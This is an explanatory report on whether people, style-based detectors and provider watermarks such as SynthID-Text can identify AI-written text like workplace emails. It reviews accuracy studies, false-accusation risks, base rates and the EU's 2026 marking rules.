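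A better balanced test suggests that people have a modest ability to recognise AI-written text. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, analysed 7,943 judgments by 214 people on 500 texts across ten genres. Humans had written half of the texts. People were right about 59% of the time, while two detection programs reached 88%.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 Czech speakers on pairs of passages about 100 words long, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. Participants who got no feedback until the end picked the human passage 55.4% of the time.

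Nearly all these studies used GPT-4o or models of about the same age or older, and people now have much better ones. The newest model named in any of the studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of two that altered LinkedIn posts for *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026). Readers in that study were right in 49.1% of 856 judgments, or 56.5% if "don't know" answers are excluded.

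| Study | Readers | Texts | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 5 selected people who often write with AI | 300 English articles | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-pro | 299 of 300 by majority vote |
| Same study | 4 people who don't write with AI | 60 of the same articles | GPT-4o | About 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 specialists in language technology | 16 datasets in 9 languages, mostly in pairs | 11, including GPT-4o | 87.6% |
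| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 people | 500 texts in 10 genres | Various | About 59% |
| Milička and colleagues | 254 Czech speakers | Pairs of 100-word passages | GPT-4o | 55.4% without feedback, 65.1% with it |
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 people, mostly educated Europeans | News fragments | 6, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | No detectable difference in ratings |
| *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* | 856 judgments | LinkedIn posts | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 3 | 49.1%, or 56.5% without "don't know" |

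### Practice in writing with AI

The best evidence on why these results differ comes from the first batch of articles in the study by Russell and colleagues. Experts and non-experts read the same 60 articles, so the gap between their results must come from differences between the readers, not from length, genre or model.

Finding good readers took some effort, however. Russell and colleagues began with one excellent reader, then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds and tested them on five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Only four of the ten passed both this trial and the full batch of 60, so the study shows only what some heavy users can do. The selection doesn't explain the experts' later success, because they went on to judge 240 articles that had played no part in it.

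Milička and colleagues found that frequent users of language models were no better at the task than people who seldom used them. The two results may be compatible, because the kind of use probably matters more than the amount. One of the weak readers in the American study used chatbots daily, but not for writing. Someone who edits chatbot drafts for a living gets much more practice than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes, because the editor critically reads a lot of text that they already know is machine-written.

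Knowing the subject and reading similar documents at work don't seem to be enough for people to reliably recognise AI-written text. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows could not tell AI-written personal statements for a fellowship from human-written ones. In another, 63 university lecturers correctly identified 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human-written ones.

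### Length, comparison and genre

A longer text gives readers more evidence of who wrote it. The experts read whole articles, in which they could notice that the quotations all sounded alike or that the ending repeated the beginning, while the Czech participants had only 100 words. Wang and colleagues recorded their lowest score, 50.1%, for Arabic tweets, which are short and were in four dialects.

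The tweets were also harder to judge because readers saw them one at a time. In most of the other datasets, readers saw a human text beside a machine text on the same subject and chose the one that seemed more human. Wang and colleagues found this easier than judging a single text. The Illinois professors who compared their students' apologies had a similar advantage. Comparison alone isn't enough, since the Czech participants also saw pairs and did only slightly better than chance.

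Genre also affects accuracy, but the pattern is hard to summarise. One reader of Vietnamese scored 80.3% on news but 50.7% on Wikipedia articles, even when the texts were shown in pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it. But Kalashnikova and colleagues found AI text easier to identify in structured and factual formats than in complex ones, which is hard to reconcile with the Wikipedia result. *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes research in which readers struggled to identify AI-written short stories and often preferred them.

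Readers' ability to recognise AI-written text may also depend on whether the content is true. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026) found that people recognised AI-written news as AI-written 58.6% of the time when the story was fake and 44.6% when it was true. Readers may treat a dubious claim as a sign of machine authorship. If so, they will tend to miss accurate AI-written messages, and most AI-written messages people get at work are presumably accurate.

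### Asking the model to sound human

Readers recognise a chatbot's default style more easily than the style it can produce on request. Wang and colleagues had their readers write new prompts based on what had given the machine texts away, asking the models for specific details, less formulaic structure and more variety in length and mood. When the same readers judged the new texts, their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%. Some of the new texts were still obvious, such as Arabic tweets that ended in irrelevant hashtags or were inappropriately cheerful.

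A vague request seems to do much less. In the LinkedIn study, telling a model "not to sound like AI" didn't produce the least detectable posts from either model. Of the four prompts tried with Claude, this one tied for the most detectable posts, and readers identified 52.6% of the posts it produced.

Russell and colleagues paid their experts to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader using it. The panel's vote was still right on all 60 articles in that batch, but the experts were less sure of themselves, and one of them caught none of the AI articles. A sender with a good prompt therefore has a fair chance of getting past any one reader, even a skilled one.

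### What feedback teaches

Half of the participants in the Czech experiment learned after each pair whether they had been right. They answered 65.1% of pairs correctly on average, nearly ten percentage points more than the others, and improved over only 17 pairs.

Participants who got feedback seem to have improved mostly by giving up false beliefs. Participants expected AI text to be stiff and formal. They also assumed that the easier passage to read was written by a person, although they found the AI passage easier about 70% of the time. Jakesch's participants made a similar mistake when they took good grammar as a sign of a human writer. Several people who got no feedback were repeatedly wrong, presumably because nothing prompted them to drop a bad strategy.

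Practice without correction improves accuracy less. Kalashnikova and colleagues measured a learning effect of only 0.1% to 0.2%. Loth and colleagues saw accuracy improve over the first 15 to 20 texts, then decline after about 30 as people tired and increasingly called everything fake. Training readers to recognise text from GPT-3, an earlier model, raised their accuracy to only about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*.

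Even 65% accuracy means being wrong about one time in three. Seventeen pairs is very little practice, and nobody knows how accurate ordinary readers would become with several hundred. The results for the editors in the American study may be the closest available evidence.

### The cues skilled readers use

Russell and colleagues asked their experts to explain every verdict, and then counted how often the explanations mentioned each type of clue.

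| Clue | Share of explanations | What the experts associated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53% | Overused words such as "testament" and "crucial" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | "Not only … but also", and examples that always come in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No mistakes, and few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 24% | Safe writing without surprises or jokes |
| Quotations | 22% | Speakers who all sound like the article |
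| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation and irrelevant detail |

The non-experts looked at some of the same features as the experts but drew the wrong conclusions. They suspected any fancy word, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused. They also thought people were more likely than machines to write grammatical sentences. And they treated a neutral tone as a sign of AI, which led them to flag a lot of ordinary journalism.

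Wang and colleagues also found that, across their nine languages, human writers gave more names, dates and places and showed more knowledge of local culture and religion. Human texts varied more in length, structure and mood. Machine texts had tidier formatting and sometimes slipped into another language, so a Japanese answer might contain some Chinese.

Several of these cues soon stop working as models change. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet included a person named Emily or Sarah, and one expert had learned to look for such names. The next model, o1-pro, tended to use the names of real people. Its articles also contained contractions and slang, which misled the expert who relied on informality as a sign of human writing. An expert who had never used Claude did worse on the batch with Claude's articles, apparently because they had learned the words typical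 of a different model.

The other experts adapted to o1-pro by paying more attention to what made a text seem human, such as a journalist who keeps writing "says" where a model would vary it with "notes" and "explains". They also noticed that the articles written to evade them used titles like "Dr." and "Prof." too often. So readers who keep up with new models can still recognise AI-written text after a particular list of words goes out of date. A list memorised in 2024 would probably do more harm than good now, because people use those words too. When the experts wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because the writer had used a word like "delve" or "crucial".

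Originality and concrete detail look more durable as tests, but they work poorly on correspondence. Many project updates written by people contain no surprises or jokes. A model gives generic details mainly when it has no specific ones, and an agent that can read the sender's inbox can find specific ones there.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) found that software can still recognise the writing of current models, so machine prose must still differ from human prose. Whether people can still notice the difference is uncertain, because the strongest results for human readers all involve models from around 2024.

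### Short messages with more than one author

The articles that skilled readers judged so well don't closely resemble the messages people get at work. The LinkedIn posts are closer because they are short and professional, and AI altered existing posts rather than writing new ones from scratch. Readers recognised 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the altered ones. They called the altered posts human as often as they called them AI, even though the researchers had asked them to look for AI. Zhu and Molnar found that unprompted readers don't suspect AI, which suggests that people would recognise even fewer altered posts outside a study, where nobody asks them to look.

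When people write with AI help, it is also unclear what counts as a right answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) had 21 people write opinion pieces on remote work with help from a chatbot, and warned about half of them that a detector would scan the result. He then showed 251 judges pairs of these pieces and asked which one a human had written, without telling them that every writer had access to AI. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. Perhaps the warning made people put more of themselves into the writing, although Tabach found no difference in any feature he measured. With only 21 writers, a few distinctive ones could also explain the result.

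Desai and colleagues ask both who wrote the prose and who had the ideas. Most tests of human readers cover only the first question, so a reader who scores well may still misjudge how much thought the sender gave the message.

Colleagues have an advantage over the participants in these tests, who judged strangers' writing. Carmen knew how her colleague usually wrote, and a sudden change of style is evidence of AI use. But people also write differently when they are upset or being careful, as they might be after a difficult meeting. None of these experiments measured how much knowing the writer helps.

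Colleagues can also reply to a message, and conversation may reveal an AI that a prepared message wouldn't. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions* describes a pilot in which people chatted by text with a partner on a fictional dating app, each asking and answering three questions. By July 2026, participants had correctly identified 17 of 18 AI partners. One noticed that the partner kept using full stops and didn't pick up on the participant's tone. These results are promising, but the researchers hadn't yet finished the conversations between two humans, and participants who suspected every partner would have identified all 18 AIs.

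### Wrongly accusing someone

An accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally, but their consequences are very different. A manager who fails to spot an AI-written update has usually lost little. If she accuses an employee who wrote every word himself, she has insulted him, and he has no easy way to prove her wrong. Desai and colleagues make the same point about teachers who grade essays and judges who award prizes. They give an example from the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. In May, people accused a writer of using AI, and the magazine that had published the story investigated by asking Claude. The writer was cleared of misconduct, and the story won the overall prize.

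Even a fairly good reader will make many false accusations if people wrote most of the messages. Suppose AI wrote 20 out of 100 emails. A reader as accurate as the average expert in the American study would flag about 17 of them, along with four or five of the 80 human-written ones, so roughly one accusation in five would be wrong. The LinkedIn readers labelled 43% of the altered posts and about 22% of the human posts as AI. At those rates, a reader would flag about nine AI emails and 18 human-written ones, so two accusations in three would be wrong.

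Readers can't rely on their confidence, either. Among the Czech participants who got no feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose, and their most confident answers were less accurate than chance. Participants who learned their results as they went along did not show this pattern. Someone who suspects that AI wrote a colleague's email usually doesn't find out whether it did, so she is in the same position as the participants without feedback.

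## Software that judges authorship from style

A reader who doubts her own judgment can paste a message into a style detector and get back a figure such as "98% AI-generated". Detectors have improved much since 2023, and on long texts the best ones now do better than the average skilled reader. But researchers have mostly tested them on essays, articles and abstracts, and a two-paragraph email is harder to judge.

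### How a detector produces a score

The older method measures how predictable the wording is. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, so a detector can run a finished text through a model and average how likely each word was. Text with a high average has low "perplexity", and the detector counts this as evidence of a machine, because models tend to pick high-probability words. But people also write predictable phrases, such as "I hope this email finds you well", so the method can mistake human writing for a machine's.

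DetectGPT, a 2023 method, refines the idea by comparing the probability of a text with that of many slightly altered copies. Nearly any small change tends to make machine-written text less probable, whereas changes to human text can make it more or less probable.

Commercial detectors now use classifiers, which are neural networks trained on texts whose origin is known. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), GPTZero learns from large collections of human and machine text, while Pangram learns from human texts matched with very similar machine-written ones. Matching helps because a network trained on human restaurant reviews and machine-written essays might learn only to tell reviews from essays.

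A reader can also ask a chatbot, as Carmen did. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models the same prompt and a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55% accurate about who wrote the prose, GPT-5.2 reached 75% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. A chatbot's opinion was close to chance two years ago but is now some evidence of who wrote a text, at least with a careful prompt and a document of several hundred words.

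### From error rates to the chance that a flag is right

Whatever method a detector uses, someone has to choose a threshold score above which it flags a text. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested an old open-source detector that, at a threshold of 0.5, missed fewer than 2% of AI texts but also flagged 95% of human ones.

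The chance that a detector's flag is right depends on its false positive rate and on how common AI-written messages are. The same is true of a human reader's suspicions. Suppose AI wrote 100 out of 1,000 messages and the detector catches 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human messages, so 90 of its 99 flags are right. With a rate of 5%, it flags 45 human messages, so a third of its 135 flags are wrong.

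| AI-written messages per 1,000 | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
| 10 | 5% | 9 | About 50 | 15% |

The detector catches the same share of AI text in every row. In an office where hardly anyone uses AI, even a 1% false positive rate means that a flagged text is at least as likely to be human-written as AI-written.

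A "98%" result from detection software doesn't settle who wrote a message. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that the figure may be a rescaled score or the estimated share of sentences that look machine-written. To be the probability that AI wrote the message, it would have to include an assumption about how common AI writing is among similar messages, and a software company can't know how common it is in a particular office.

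### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews and résumés, and had four models write a counterpart to each. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written, GPTZero flagged 0.7%, and Originality.ai flagged 0.1% but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked Pangram first of seven detectors, with GPTZero second.

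Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's maker, ran a much larger test with current models. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged none of 9,687 human-written English texts. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general chatbot model with no special training for the task, also caught 97% and flagged one of the human-written texts.

These results don't carry over to every kind of text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models reduce published abstracts to their key points and then write new abstracts from those points. Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 original abstracts, but it labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer as fully human. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of mathematical passages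 by GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 as AI or mixed.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of existing abstracts. The table gives their results for abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when nobody could have used a chatbot on the originals.

| Test | AI texts | Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
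| Jabarian and Imas | Counterparts to everyday texts, by four models | Pangram | 0% | 1.3% to 2.7% |
| Same test | Same | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| Same test | Same | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7% to 37% |
| Desai and colleagues | Fully AI-written documents | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Abstracts rewritten by 23 models | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8% |
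| Karr and colleagues | Abstracts polished by one model | Pangram 3.2 | 0% | 36% |
| Same test | Same | GPTZero | 0% | 62% |

The best detectors rarely flag long texts written by people, but the share of AI writing they miss varies widely. A flag from one of them is therefore strong evidence that a model contributed to the wording of a long text, while a verdict of "human" is much weaker evidence that no model did. Results from worse detectors deserve less trust. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a test of 13 detectors in which false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%.

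Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors to see why some models go undetected. A detector trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, although detection had been above 99% for the model before it. Detection failed most when a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Training a separate detector for each model and flagging any abstract that at least one of them flagged solved this problem but produced more false positives. Each detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human abstracts, but often different ones, so the 23 together wrongly flagged 11.9%.

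### Short messages

A couple of phrases can greatly change a score based on 50 words. *How Short Is Too Short?* explains that scores for human-written texts spread out as the texts get shorter, so more of those scores may cross a threshold chosen for long texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), cutting texts to 50 words lowered the detection rate of Fast-DetectGPT, an open-source detector, from 72% to 32%. RADAR appeared to improve, but it flagged 61% of the human texts. Binoculars stayed stable.

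Commercial detectors perform better. On passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on genre, though they tested only 160 human-written passages. At a rate of 2.5%, one in five flagged messages would be human-written in the example with 100 AI-written messages.

Developers can reduce false positives on short texts by setting a separate threshold for each text length. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) did this for a detector of Kazakh text and also trained it on shorter passages. The false positive rate at 50 words fell to 1.3%, but the detector then caught only 67% of machine-written excerpts. The study recommends that detectors show the error rate for a text's length beside the score, which would help anyone checking an email.

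*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that AI-generated messages on Reddit and Telegram were harder to detect when the model had seen the conversation they belonged to. The same may be true of email replies, since an agent answering someone's email normally has the whole thread.

### Polishing and disguise

Paraphrasing software can help AI-written text evade detectors. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that repeated paraphrasing cut the share of AI texts one detector caught from 100% to 60%, at a false positive rate of 1%. Companies now sell "humanizers" designed to evade detection. When Jabarian and Imas tried one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed around half the texts or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. A year later, Karr and colleagues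 used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI texts. Whether a humanizer works appears to depend on both the product and the detector.

Karr and colleagues conclude that someone who has AI polish her own work is more likely to be punished than someone who has AI write everything and then disguises it. Their results for AI-polished abstracts support this, since the detector Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. But they asked the model to improve the prose and didn't limit it to correcting grammar, so the result is weak evidence about spellcheckers.

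It is debatable whether flagging a text that a model has polished is an error, since the model chose many of the words. Desai and colleagues count any text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even when the model changed only about 2% of the words, whereas Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. An institution has to decide which uses of AI it objects to before it can say how often its detector is wrong. The error rate also depends on which verdicts count as detections. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted low-confidence ones.

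Some software has also been used to judge who had the ideas in a text. In the test by Desai and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol did this with 90% accuracy. This is closer to what a reader wants to know about effort, but the documents averaged 751 words, and the result may not hold for a short email, which may contain only one idea.

### Writers using a second language

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. According to Schnell, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and all seven flagged the same 18. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though AI had now helped write the essays. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that simplifying the words in American eighth-graders'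 essays led detectors to flag more of them.

The cause was perplexity. People writing in a second language often use common words and familiar constructions, which a language model finds predictable.

That finding describes tools from early 2023 and a small set of essays, though people still repeat it as a fact about detectors in general. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors for essays from the Graduate Record Examination and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) likewise concludes that a carefully developed detector need not be biased. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a significant gap only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Most emails are shorter than that, so detectors may still be biased against non-native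 writers when judging them. The same study raises the possibility that detectors misjudge autistic writers, but the evidence so far is anecdotal.

### Whether better models will make detection impossible

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that detection must get harder as models improve. Imagine that every possible email has one probability of coming from a person and another of coming from a model. The total variation distance between the two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no email could come from both. For any detector, however clever:

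detection rate ≤ false positive rate + distance

A detector can catch 90% of AI texts while flagging 1% of human ones only if the total variation distance between the distributions of AI and human text is at least 0.89. At a distance of 0.1, a detector with the same false positive rate could catch at most 11% of AI texts.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the inequality but point out that a reader can collect more text. One toss is barely any help in telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time, but a few thousand tosses are enough. Likewise, if single samples differ at all, the distance between two collections of them approaches 1 as the collections grow. The amount of text needed grows with 1/δ², where δ is the distance for a single sample, so half the distance requires four times as much text.

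Both results are correct, as Schnell notes. They differ in how close machine writing comes to human writing and how much text the reader has.

Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that better models would write more like humans, and supported this with artificial data and with versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019. So far, recent results go against this assumption. If a detector catches 97% of AI texts and flags 0.01% of human ones, the inequality implies that the distance between the AI and human texts tested is at least about 0.97. Models have improved enormously since 2023, but their writing still differs from human writing, perhaps because companies train them to be helpful and clear and not to write like a randomly chosen person. Claude Fable 5.2 almost always identified which company's model had written a text when the company was Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The pessimists have a better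 case when a sender uses a humanizer, because the sender is then deliberately making the text more like human writing.

Collecting more text helps most when the samples are independent, but often there is only one email. Its sentences share a topic and an author, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that such dependence increases the amount of text needed.

Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, disputes an assumption shared by both sides of the debate over detection, that human writing has a single known distribution. A university doesn't know how a particular student writes. Suppose one student's natural style is at a distance of 0.05 from a model's, and the university requires a false positive rate of at most 1% for every student. The share of AI-written work its detector catches can't exceed the false positive rate plus that distance, so it can catch at most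 6%.

Garland's numbers are illustrative, and the near-zero false positive rates in recent tests suggest that very few people write that much like a model, at least at length. For those few, though, checking more text doesn't help. If a detector mistakes someone's ordinary style for a machine's, running it on fifty of her emails will repeat the mistake many times. A second detector may not help either, since seven detectors all wrongly flagged the same 18 human-written essays.

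### Estimating a share and accusing a person

A detector that is too unreliable for judging individuals can still measure how much of a large collection is AI-written. In the example with a 5% false positive rate and a 90% detection rate, the detector flags 135 of 1,000 messages, or 13.5%. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10%, which is the true share. A third of the flags are wrong, but the number of wrong flags in a large collection is predictable, so the calculation can correct for them. Audits of newspapers can use detectors in this way.

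Estimating the share of AI-written texts from the share a detector flags requires error rates that hold for those texts, and the detection rate depends heavily on which models people used. If a detector almost never flags human writing, the share it flags is best read as a minimum. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero went from none to 8.9%. The rise is good evidence that AI wording has entered published abstracts, although the two detectors give different estimates of how much.

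Some institutions already act on individual scores. Nakajima and Mizuno report that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, screened its 2026 position papers with Pangram and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. If Pangram's false positive rate was as low on these papers as on scientific abstracts, it probably flagged no paper written entirely by people. This is fairly strong evidence about the wording, but it doesn't show how much of the thinking was the authors' own.

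A detector score is weak support for an accusation over a single email, because the text is short, the sender may have asked only for help with her English, and the person checking seldom knows the detector's error rate for such messages. Karr and colleagues, like Garland, conclude that a score should never be the only evidence of misconduct. Puccetti's (2026) study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, similarly treats style detection as a possible supplement to watermarks and attached records. When work is disputed, Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work. Few people keep drafts of an email, so in most offices the only option is to ask the sender about it.

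## Watermarks and signed records that providers attach

Style detectors use phrasing to identify machine-written text, but some people write with the same phrasing. A language model's provider can avoid this problem by building a hidden pattern into the text as the model generates it. Several large providers started or extended this kind of marking in 2026, mainly because European law now requires it. They also attach signed records to files, but people reading an email rarely receive these records.

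### How SynthID-Text marks a text

The best-documented method in wide use is SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. Claude's watermark is a version of it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates probabilities for the next token, then uses a random number to pick one. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…", the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". SynthID-Text keeps the model's probabilities but replaces the random number with one that anyone with a secret key can recompute later.

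Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. The software combines the key with the last few words to make a number called a seed, which determines whether each candidate word scores 0 or 1. The scores look random to anyone without the key. The software then draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, or picks either at random if they tie. An odd word such as "nubilous" almost never appears, because the model gives it a very low probability. The software makes a new seed and new scores for each word because the preceding words have changed, so "grey" might score 1 in this sentence and 0 in the next.

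The full method is a knockout tournament. In the version that *MirrorMark* (2026) describes, the number of candidates doubles with each extra round, and each round uses fresh scores. The experiments in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) used 31 rounds and took the seed from the four preceding tokens. Thirty-one rounds would need more than two billion draws for every word, so the software gets the same result from a formula, which it applies once per round:

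new probability = old probability × (1 + the word's score − the average score)

The average weights each word's score by its probability. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the average is 0.6, and the probability of "overcast" rises to 0.6 × 1.4, or 84%. If the scores are reversed, it falls to 36%. If both words score 0 or both score 1, it stays at 60%. These four combinations are equally likely, and the average of 84, 36, 60 and 60 is 60, the model's original figure.

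*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) gives the general result, which holds for any set of probabilities and any number of rounds. Marking therefore doesn't make the model more likely to choose any particular word in the long run. Google DeepMind also tested this on users by marking the text in part of Gemini's traffic. Anthropic reports that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked text.

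### How much text a check needs

To check a text, the detector recomputes each word's score from the key and the preceding words, then averages the scores. It doesn't need the prompt or the sender's account.

Someone who writes without the model has no access to the scores, so about half her words score 1 and the average is near 0.50, whatever her style. A style detector can mistake a second-language writer's plain vocabulary for a machine's, but that vocabulary has no connection with a secret key. However, the same word after the same preceding words always gets the same score. A form letter that repeats a sentence five times therefore provides only one set of independent scores for that sentence, and the detector has to allow for the repetition.

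Marked text averages above 0.50, by an amount that depends on how often more than one word could plausibly come next. With a single round, the average is 0.50 plus a quarter of the chance that the two candidates differ. In the weather example they differ 48% of the time, so the expected score is 0.62. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", both candidates will be "Mathematica", so the score can't help show whether the text is marked. If the candidates differ one time in five over a whole message, marked text averages 0.55.

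The more the average varies by chance, the harder it is for a detector to distinguish 0.55 from 0.50. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for scores of 0 and 1 is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of words. At 400 words it is 0.025, so marked text should average 2 standard errors above unmarked text. The last column of the table assumes that the detector flags a text only if its average reaches a level that 1% of unmarked texts would reach.

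| Words | Standard error | Expected gap, in standard errors | Marked texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.7 | About 5% |
| 400 | 0.025 | 2.0 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 3.2 | 80% |

At 50 words, roughly one in four messages without a watermark would score as high as a typical watermarked one by chance. The gap between the scores of watermarked and unwatermarked text grows with the square root of the length, so doubling the gap takes four times as much text.

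Real watermarks do better than this simplified one because each word carries a score from every round. Later rounds add less, since there are fewer different words left to choose from. OpenAI has published figures for its own method, textGrain. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, with a target false positive rate of 1%, the textGrain detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics, where the model has less freedom in choosing words.

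Neither method works on a two-line reply. The EU's code of practice for providers allows for this by exempting texts under 200 tokens from watermarking, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. Many apologies and project updates are shorter than that.

Another advantage of the simple average is that its false positive rate can be calculated by arithmetic. SynthID-Text also comes with a detector trained on sample texts to estimate the probability of a watermark directly. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids that detector in its tests, partly because the detector's results depend on its training texts, and warns that a false positive "can constitute a wrongful accusation".

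### Who marks text, and who can check it

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires generative AI providers to add machine-readable marks to their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, 2026). The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Providers had until 2 December to make older models comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

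A provider can show that it complies by signing a voluntary Code of Practice and following its measures. A provider that doesn't sign must show the authorities that its own method is adequate. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The total was 266 when signatories of the other section, which covers the labelling of deepfakes and some published text, were included. The European Commission's list of signatories doesn't include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, but the law still applies to them if they offer their systems in the EU.

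Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit marking to one region. At the start of December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models that carry the text watermark, including several released long before the law took effect. Six of the older models may not carry it reliably if a developer changes certain settings that control how the model picks words. The mark applies at the model level, so emails that Claude drafts or sends from someone's account should carry it, although a short email will contain too little of it to detect.

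Hardly any recipients can check for the watermark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview, open to eligible organisations such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and EU civil society groups. Some businesses can also use it to check their own Claude output. A manager like Carmen, who wonders whether a colleague's email was AI-written, isn't eligible on either ground. Stellman (2026) made the same complaint in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* in late November, more than three months after Anthropic said it would "soon" offer a way to check.

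OpenAI moved later and more cautiously. On 5 October it announced the textGrain watermark for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, but only for eligible users in the EU and in stages over the following weeks. Developers anywhere can turn the watermark on for some of the OpenAI models they build on, but it is off by default. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". It is unclear how far the rollout has got. On 6 November, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that tracks the subject, could not confirm that the watermark had reached individual users.

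OpenAI's detector reports whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and reveals nothing about the user or the conversation. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use it, and they have to apply case by case. OpenAI says it restricts access because the detector could miss watermarks or produce false positives.

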